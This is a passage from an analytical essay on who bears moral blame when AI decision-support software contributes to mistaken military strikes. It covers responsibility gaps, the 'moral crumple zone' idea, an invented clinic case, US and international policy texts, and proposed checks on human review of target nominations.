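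Their limit therefore rules out the cases that matter most here, though the idea could be extended to commanders who adopt targeting software. This would have a practical benefit, since an officer who had signed for a program's mistakes would probably ask harder questions about its tests. But a promise to take the blame does not create fault. A mother who promises to answer for whatever her adult son breaks has to pay for a window he breaks, but she did not break it. An officer who would lose the post by refusing also probably would not be agreeing freely. And the promise means little if a mistake has no consequences for those who made it, as the Kabul strike had none for the staff behind it.

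### Sharing blame and blaming institutions

A person's blame for a death depends on what that person did, knew and could have done, not on how many others took part. People sometimes talk as if ten people who contribute to a death each get a tenth of the blame, but if two men push a third off a roof, each is fully to blame. Likewise, a commander who ignores a warning is no less at fault because an analyst ignored it too.

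Wood and Rebera (2026) write in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that when software takes over part of a person's role, responsibility "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated". This is a good rule for a military to adopt, because someone must then decide who answers for each task. But it is too strong as a claim about blame. A strike may kill a family even though one person labelled a picture sensibly, another chose a defensible cut-off for identifying targets, and a third approved the strike on good evidence. Moving tasks between these people does not guarantee that any of them is at fault.

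An institution might be to blame when no individual is. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it chooses. An army can meet these conditions even when none of its members does. For example, the analyst who noted the changes in Minab could not connect two databases, but the Pentagon could have.

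The judges at Nuremberg recognized a problem with blaming institutions when they said that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes. An army cannot go to prison, taxpayers pay its compensation, and the officers who made the bad decisions may escape blame if the system is blamed instead. The conditions for holding an institution responsible also fit a single army better than the loose network of agencies and contractors behind a targeting program, which may have no common view of what it is doing. It makes most sense to blame the institution as well as individuals. Someone then has a duty to connect the databases, and this need not excuse a commander who overrode an alert.

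### Tolerable gaps and different kinds of gap

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that machines may sometimes kill without anyone being to blame. According to the summary of their view in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), society tolerates the occasional collapse of a bridge or building when everyone took reasonable care. They argue that it can also tolerate AI failures if the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

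Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that this account comes close to assuming what it has to prove. Engineers broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers and developers are still arguing about what it means for AI. War also differs because the people who risk dying on a bridge mostly use it, while the families near a suspected workshop bear the risk of a mistake for the benefit of the army attacking them, and had no say in the error rate. They might reasonably accept the software if it made mistaken strikes rarer, but not if the error rate per strike stayed the same and the software allowed ten times as many strikes.

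Responsibility gaps also occur without learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to the "problem of many hands" in bureaucracies and companies, where it is hard to trace a bad outcome to any one person. In their view, AI makes this older problem worse by adding people to the chain and making decisions harder to explain. They also distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

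| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | How it could go missing in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame for wrongdoing | Everyone relied reasonably on someone else's work |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons to each other | The commander cannot say why the program ranked this building first |
| Public accountability | Officials explain themselves to a public forum, which can question and judge them | The military keeps its investigation secret |
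| Active responsibility | People know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers think civilian harm is the army's concern, or reviewers cannot resist pressure to hurry |

These gaps need different remedies. Punishing the operator after a mistaken strike would not explain to a victim's family why the program selected their house, and a full public explanation might show that nobody deserved punishment. The Minab strike has left at least a gap in public accountability, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. Without those findings, nobody can judge whether the strike also left a gap in culpability, though the reported alerts suggest that it did not.

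### Blame on the nearest person

One person may also receive too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She found that people could wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation (quoted by EPIC, a network of ethnographers).

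Talk of keeping a human in the loop can encourage this. In the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish says such talk reassures people that human judgement can always override automation, when control is more complicated in practice. *Meaningful human command* applies the idea of the crumple zone to soldiers. Militaries like to distinguish "good apples", who do their best under pressure, from "bad apples", who knowingly break the rules, and "mad apples", who have lost their moral bearings. The paper adds the "cooked apple", a sane and conscientious soldier who ends up as the crumple zone in a confusing information environment.

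An operator who gets 20 seconds to review a nomination fits the description well in terms of control. The operator can reject the target but has no time to find a reason to, and someone else chose the data, the cut-off and the time limit. The operator is the easiest person to blame when the Pentagon names operators and their superiors, not the software, as responsible for lawful use and the supplier disclaims responsibility for the data.

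But American practice fits Elish's pattern less well, because usually nobody has taken the blame. The military disciplined no one for the Navy jet lost in 2003 or for the Kabul strike, and the one letter of censure after Iran Air 655 did not stand. After Kunduz, those who faced action included a general. These cases do not refute Elish's idea, since she drew it from selected accidents and did not measure how often it happens. But they suggest that in war the more common danger is that nobody is held responsible.

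Operators with little control still have some. An operator who gets 20 seconds per name has an excellent excuse on the first day. After six months, the operator may have heard that one name in ten is wrong and watched colleagues approve everything. By then they could at least report the problem, ask for more time or request another job. The excuse gets weaker as the operator learns more, although a conscript who faces punishment for refusing has a better one than a volunteer officer.

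### Does a target deserve a person's attention?

Even a correct strike might wrong the person it kills if nobody properly considered whether to kill them. Sparrow thinks attackers owe it to their enemies that someone at least accepts responsibility for their deaths, and that attackers who don't do this treat the enemy like vermin. He adds that the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If someone approved the strike in 20 seconds, the relatives can be told who it was, but there are hardly any reasons to give them.

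One reply is that a man would rather be spared by an accurate machine than killed by a thoughtful officer who got it wrong. This is surely true, but it doesn't make the officer's attention worthless, since an army can often have both an accurate machine and a thoughtful officer. A better reply is that attackers have never given most victims of war individual attention. An artillery crew shelling a trench knows nothing about the men in it. But the crew attacks them as members of a fighting unit at its position. When a program picks out one man from a city because of his phone records, the attack depends on a claim about him in particular, so the case for having a person examine that claim is stronger.

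Wood and colleagues see a special danger in software that nominates targets, because it can let people offload the decision about who might live or die while formally keeping it. They think autonomous weapons may raise this worry less. That seems plausible when an officer has to decide in advance what an anti-ship missile may attack. The officer knows the decision is theirs, whereas a reviewer with a ranked list can feel that the program has already decided.

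### What practical judgement can add

Wood and Rebera argue that a good commander sees things that no rule or score captures. They mention the "naked soldier" cases made famous by Walzer, in which a soldier has a lawful enemy in his sights but hesitates because the man is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A program could identify the man correctly without detecting what made the soldier hesitate. Wood and Rebera claim only that a person can notice the moral question, not that killing the man would be wrong.

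Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A tired or overloaded commander makes worse decisions, and a novice uses up more judgement than a veteran on the same decision. They therefore argue that commanders should by default avoid opaque software, whose users can't see how it reaches its results. Commanders should use it only if they would otherwise run out of judgement before making all their critical decisions, and if simpler software or other people can't take over the work. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of judgement that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0. If they finish well above that, they delegated too much.

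Knowing one's limits is sensible advice, but remaining energy is a poor guide for targeting because nobody can measure it and exhausted people are bad at noticing how exhausted they are. A commander who plans to finish the day with almost no energy also has none to spare if the enemy attacks at midnight.

The fact that nobody can write human insight down as rules doesn't prove that it is beyond machines. Developers can't write rules for recognising a face either, yet programs learn to do it from examples. Matthias noted in 2004 that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers cannot put into an algorithm. A better reason to want a person to make the judgement is that a person can care about the answer and be responsible for it.

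Intuition also helps more with some doubts than with others. A commander may sense that a bathing man should not be killed. But to have good intuition about whether a roof covers a workshop or a clinic, someone would need to have seen many such roofs and learned afterwards what was under them, which targeting staff often never do. The crews in Kabul had hours to use their judgement and still mistook water containers for bombs.

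The idea of limited judgement is more useful for assigning blame. If a superior gives a reviewer 300 names a day, and everybody knows a person can think carefully about only 40, the superior is responsible for the lack of careful thought about the other 260.

### Moral injury and distance

Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Drone crews can experience it even when they work thousands of miles from the people they kill, because closeness also depends on what people see. A crew may watch a man play with his children for days before the strike and then watch the neighbours collect the bodies.

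Someone who approves names from a list may see none of this. Suffering less than drone crews would be good for these reviewers but not necessarily for civilians, because unease is one of the things that makes people look again. The Future of Life Institute reports a related worry from the philosopher Peter Asaro. In his opinion, commanders feel less responsible for systems as those systems become more sophisticated and less predictable.

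Feelings are an unreliable guide to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels worse about it than a bystander does. An operator who did everything possible may be troubled by a strike for years, while the officer who set the time limit feels no guilt.

### One clinic and four people

Suppose that a program nominates a building as a drone workshop. The building has been a clinic for six months, and the strike kills nine people. Four people contributed to the mistake:

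- The data owner runs the database and had received a correction about the clinic. It was one of 4,000 waiting for attention. The data owner had twice asked for more staff but had not thought of dealing with medical sites first.
- The threshold setter, an engineer at the contractor, lowered the program's cut-off because the army wanted more targets. Nominations rose from 200 to 400 a week, and wrong nominations from 10 to 50. The engineer reported this in writing.
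- The commander read the report, kept the lower cut-off and limited each review to 60 seconds, although nothing urgent required more targets. The commander then approved the strike.
- The operator saw a passing score and a picture of a roof, found nothing wrong in 60 seconds and recommended the strike. Nobody had told the operator about the error rate.

The table below shows roughly how the theories divide the blame. The last row predicts who will be blamed, whether or not they deserve it.

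| View | Data owner | Threshold setter | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap argument (Matthias, Sparrow) | Little, unable to foresee this strike | Little, having disclosed the limits | Some, but less for relying on the program | Little, for the same reason |
| Known risk (*The Start Button Problem*) | Little, having started nothing | Some, for releasing the setting | Most, for using the program despite its known errors | Some, for recommending the strike |
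| Acceptance in advance, extended to lethal strikes | None without prior agreement | Full, if the engineer freely agreed | Full, if the commander freely agreed | None, having never learned the risk |
| Shared blame according to fault | Some, for not putting clinics first | Some, for a change that would predictably kill civilians | Most, for keeping the setting and the time limit | Little or none |
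| Institutional blame | Less, because the army refused more staff | Less, because the army asked for the change | Some, with the army bearing the rest | Little |
| Tolerable gap (Simpson and Müller) | None, if the backlog was unavoidable | None, if testing and disclosure were adequate | Most, because 60 seconds was not reasonable care | None |
| Crumple zone (Elish) | Little | Little | Some | Most |

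Sharing blame according to fault seems to fit this case best, because it depends on what each person knew and could have changed. The commander knew the most about the risk and could have reduced it with a single order. The commander's decision to keep the lower cut-off added 200 nominations a week, and 40 of them, or one in five, were mistakes.

The engineer's share of the responsibility is harder to settle. Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to the users once the manufacturer has made a system's limits clear. That is reasonable if the engineer expected the army to check each nomination carefully. But if the engineer knew about the 60-second limit, the written report looks more like self-protection, and it would have been better to refuse to make the change.

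In a different version of the case, enemy drones are killing people every hour, so a longer review would cause more deaths than it prevented. The lower cut-off finds workshops that the old one missed, and the data owner deals with clinics first, but the correction about this clinic arrived ten minutes before the strike. Nine people are dead although nobody has done anything wrong. This is a real gap in culpability, though the same thing could have happened with a paper file. The state can still tell the families who decided and why, apologise, and pay compensation. Sparrow's point about what relatives are entitled to know applies even when nobody is to blame.

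## What would keep human judgement effective?

A reviewer can catch a targeting program's mistakes only with enough time, evidence that did not come from the program, and the authority to refuse. The screen also has to show how uncertain the recommendation is and how old the data are, and somebody must record each decision so that others can check it. Official texts call for human judgement but mostly omit these conditions, and several of the texts apply only to weapons, not to software that nominates targets.

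### What the official texts cover

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never defines "appropriate", but it does require that trained operators can easily understand the controls, that staff can audit the data sources, and that the armed services certify that operators have had the right training.

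The directive covers only weapon systems, so it seems to exclude Maven, which recommends targets for many different weapons. If a manufacturer built the same functions into a weapon, the directive would apply, but it would class the weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the directive's most demanding check, in which three senior officials approve a weapon before development and again before it enters service.

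A weapon's class can also depend on how crews use it. The directive classifies some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely the missile will detect only the target they chose. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy.

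On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum covers decision support because it requires all AI in national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention human judgement over the use of force.

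A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision support, and which staff would work on the risk to civilians. Meanwhile, military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

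The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command and to train users to guard against automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no minimum time or evidence for a review.

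The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, deal only with autonomous weapons. Drafts have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording allows for the difference between a missile defending a ship at sea and a weapon used in a town, but does not specify how much control either needs. Government experts then agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

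A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a treaty.

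The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not started negotiations on a treaty. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would not apply to a commander who approves 300 of a program's target nominations in an afternoon. The Red Cross has separate advice for decision-support systems, including that users should be able to check the output against another source.

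British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that someone sets in advance. A British directive from 2024 covers all military AI, including decision support. The directive will matter more if Britain carries out its plan for a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027.

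| Text | Main requirement | Does it cover decision support? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Only as part of a weapon system | On the US department |
| White House memorandum | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI | Yes | On US agencies |
| Political Declaration | A responsible human chain of command and training against automation bias | Yes | No |
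| UN drafts | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No | Undecided |
| British policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | This phrase covers only weapons, but the 2024 directive covers all military AI | On the British ministry |
| Red Cross treaty proposal | A ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on others | No | Only if states adopt it |

The law of armed conflict applies to decision support too, but it places no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a military may use AI, as Lyngaas reports. The simplest improvement to the American rules would be to extend the directive's duties on controls, auditing and training to decision support, but a military could fulfil all three and still give each reviewer only 20 seconds per target.

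### Conditions that an inspector could check

An inspector can't measure "appropriate" judgement directly, but can look for the things a reviewer needs in order to exercise it.

| Condition | What to inspect | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | The time between opening a nomination and deciding on it | Most decisions take less time than opening the original picture |
| Independent evidence | The origin of each item in the target folder | Two reports come from the same intercepted phone |
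| Visible uncertainty and data age | The screen that the commander saw | It does not show the error rate for such targets or the date of the last picture |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | What happened to people who refused | Refusals need a written defence but approvals do not |
| A record of who decided what | One past strike, chosen at random | Nobody can find out who set the cut-off |

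A military can use exercises to measure how long a careful check takes, although no single minimum time would suit every target. If a careful check of a building takes 12 minutes, 20 reviewers working ten-hour shifts can check 1,000 buildings a day. A commander who wants 1,500 approvals a day has to find ten more reviewers or admit that some buildings will not get a careful check.

The authority to refuse is harder to inspect, because people who are afraid to object leave few traces. One sign is whether refusing takes more paperwork than approving. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered that anyone who rejects a request for counter-drone equipment must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order is meant to get equipment to troops quickly and does not change the rules for using it. But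 if a targeting staff adopted the same procedure for target nominations, a tired reviewer would find it easier to approve a strike than to refuse one. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would remove this incentive.

The record should include decisions people made long before the strike, such as the cut-off, the time limit and the version of the program. Software can log most of this automatically, so it takes little staff time. The main obstacle is probably that officers and suppliers know an investigator could use the log against them.

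### Old records and risky targets

One remedy is a hard stop in the software. If a target's record is older than a set age, the software will not pass the target on until an analyst has compared the record with a recent picture. Commanders reportedly approved targets before the Minab strike despite alerts about old records. A hard stop would have made that more difficult, provided the commanders could not switch it off themselves. In an emergency, a named senior officer could lift it for a particular target.

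An invented example shows why a record's age is a useful trigger for checking it. Suppose that 2% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. A record left unchecked for ten years then has about an 18% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% after one year. If 600 of 1,000 target records are ten years old and the rest are one year old, about 110 of the old records and eight of the newer ones are wrong. At 15 minutes per record, checking the old ones takes 150 hours, or about 1.4 hours for each wrong record. Checking the newer ones takes 100 hours, or 12.5 hours for each wrong record.

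These figures assume the pictures reveal every change, but a clinic may look like a workshop from above. Staff in a hurry might also update the date on a record without looking at the building. The software should therefore calculate a record's age from the date of the last picture an analyst examined, not from the last edit.

A military could also require extra review when a program's confidence is low or the possible harm is high. If 30 of 300 nominations qualify and each review takes two hours, the reviews would take 60 hours, which six reviewers could complete in a ten-hour day. Low confidence is a poor trigger on its own, because a program can give a high confidence score to a match between a building and an outdated record.

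The usual collateral damage estimate is a poor measure of the possible harm because it assumes that the identification is correct. Staff should instead ask who would die if it were wrong. If the building has a playground or is on a street of shops, the answer might justify an extra review, even if the target folder lists everyone inside as a soldier. A few randomly chosen nominations should get the same review. Otherwise, nobody would find out how often identifications are wrong when they are made confidently and the strikes seem to pose little risk to civilians.

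### A second analyst and planted mistakes

A second analyst who can't see the program's recommendation is less likely to repeat its mistake. The analyst would get pictures and other original data and write down what the building seems to be. Breast-screening programmes in many European countries similarly have two radiologists read each scan.

If the second analyst sees only buildings that the program has nominated, the analyst will know that the program considers each one a target, so the staff should mix in ordinary buildings. They also shouldn't reveal the program's answer and invite the analyst to reconsider. In the robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants gave their own answer first, but more than half of those the robot disagreed with reversed it. If the analyst and the program disagree, a third person should settle it.

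This remedy takes a lot of analysts' time. At half an hour each, 20 nominations and 20 ordinary buildings a day would occupy two analysts for ten hours each. With 1,000 of each, it would need 100 analysts working the same hours. A military could reasonably reserve it for planned strikes on buildings where a mistake would kill many people.

Audits of rejection rates cost much less, but a low rate can mean either that commanders are careless or that analysts made few mistakes. To tell the difference, auditors can plant false nominations and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test screeners this way, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 false nominations, their true detection rate would probably be between 56% and 94%, so auditors would need to plant more than 20 for a precise estimate.

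Planted mistakes would also help keep reviewers alert when the program is rarely wrong, because they would know that some of the nominations were certainly wrong. The software would have to block every planted nomination after the review. If it missed one, the fake target could reach a weapon and people could be killed. Running the test on a separate copy of the system would be safer, but reviewers might then realise that it was a test.

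Training is the easiest remedy to order. The White House memorandum calls for a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of AI for national security staff within 120 days. But the results of Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a short general course might make reviewers less careful. Practice on the program's actual mistakes seems more promising. To test this, the department could train a random half of a class first, then give both halves the same planted mistakes. The test would cost little, and there is no good reason to train thousands of people before running it.

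Units could adopt some of these remedies without waiting for new doctrine. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the AI targeting policies of Australia's allies and ends with five draft procedures for individual units.

### Varying the checks with the conditions

A proposal from West Point is to vary the human checks with the conditions instead of using the same ones for every strike. The pickup with long tubes under a tarpaulin makes a good test. Suppose a commander sets these rules in advance:

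- While the pickup threatens nobody immediately and a drone can keep it in view, two analysts must examine the video separately and someone must check another source.
- If men stop the pickup, pull off the tarpaulin and aim a launcher, the operator and the commander may act on what they can see.
- If dust hides the pickup, nobody may strike it, because the checks on its identity no longer work.

The pickup is 20 minutes from the nearest place where it could fire at troops. The analysts use ten of those minutes and find that the driver collected the tubes from a plumber's yard. The varying rules do better than either fixed rule would. With only the quick check, the commander might have killed a plumber. If the commander had required the full check in every case, a real rocket crew might have fired before the analysts finished.

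The proposal's weakness is that whoever decides which conditions apply may want to strike. The planners of the Iran war could have declared the whole first day urgent, including the attack on a fixed building in Minab. The rules should therefore require commanders to assess what would be lost by delaying the strike on each particular target for an hour. For most buildings, that would be very little. A commander who chooses the quicker check should also have to record why.

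The amount of human review should depend on how well the targeting program works as well as how urgent the strike is. If developers tested the program in a desert and the army is now fighting in snow, reviewers need to check more. There can't be too many levels of review, because people under fire will not remember a chart with 12.

### When delay costs lives

Officers can fairly object that delay also kills people. While analysts examine the drone workshop again, the soldiers inside may launch another attack. Directive 3000.09 allows for this, since its definition of minimising failures does not require avoiding all risk by never attacking.

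How much delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Suppose that drones from the workshop kill two people a day, and that staff are 90% sure of the building. If they are wrong, it is a clinic and a strike would kill 12 people. A further check would reduce the chance of hitting a clinic from 10% to 2%, without rejecting any real workshop. This would save 0.96 lives on average (8% of 12). Each day of delay would lead to 1.8 deaths on average (90% of two). So the check is worth making if it takes less than about 13 hours.

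If the drones killed 50 people a day, the limit would be about half an hour, which would still leave time for a 15-minute look at a recent picture. This calculation treats all deaths alike, but Haque thinks killing is worse than letting die, so he would probably accept a longer delay.

Some checks need not delay a strike. Analysts can update the records of fixed buildings in peacetime, or examine a target again while an aircraft is on its way. Software can help by finding the latest pictures and listing the evidence against a target. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, and that they should redesign it and agree with their allies now on which judgements must stay human.

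The objection is strongest in air and missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds. According to the April 2026 doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. That may be true for stopping a missile, but it is a poor reason to rush when identifying a long-standing building.

### What Congress could ask for

Witnesses raised several of these conditions at the congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, according to Military Times. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held the hearing, is a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives that can draw attention to a problem but can't pass laws.

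Other members of Congress have more power over the Pentagon. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that senators' proposals for protecting civilians have important gaps. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

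Questions that require numerical answers would be especially useful. If a senator asks whether humans make the decisions, an official can truthfully say yes and reveal little. The official would find it harder to be vague about the median review time, the share of approved targets with records over two years old, or the number of planted mistakes that reviewers missed. Some answers would have to be classified, but the armed services committees could still receive them. It would also be useful to learn that the Pentagon did not collect these figures.

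### Should the supplier have a say?

A supplier can affect how a military uses AI by attaching conditions to the sale. Early in 2026 the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In March, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

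Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

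Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered decision support in which a person approves each strike. If Claude had helped to nominate the school in Minab, the nomination would not have violated either limit. But "any lawful use" protects human judgement no better, because it leaves the government to decide what is lawful, and the law does not specify how long a review must take or what the reviewer's screen must show.

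A supplier should not have a veto over individual strikes. Its engineers usually lack the intelligence that the commander has, rules of engagement do not bind them, and nobody elected them. A company that could switch off a program during a battle might also endanger the soldiers who depend on that program. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable AI that the military relies on.

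A supplier can more reasonably set limits before the sale. A company that knows its model is unreliable at telling workshops from clinics should be free to refuse to sell it for that purpose, and the government can look for another supplier. The government replies that a few companies make the best models, so their limits could amount to military policy that voters never approved. This concern is serious, but it is a better reason to buy from several suppliers, as the memorandum also requires, than to punish one that refuses.

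Suppliers already influence the judgement by choosing labels, default cut-offs and screen designs, whatever the contract permits. They should therefore have to tell the military where they tested the program, how often it was wrong, and which checks it does not perform. If officers at Central Command had been told plainly that Maven did not look for outdated records, those who expected it to would have had a reason to check the records themselves.
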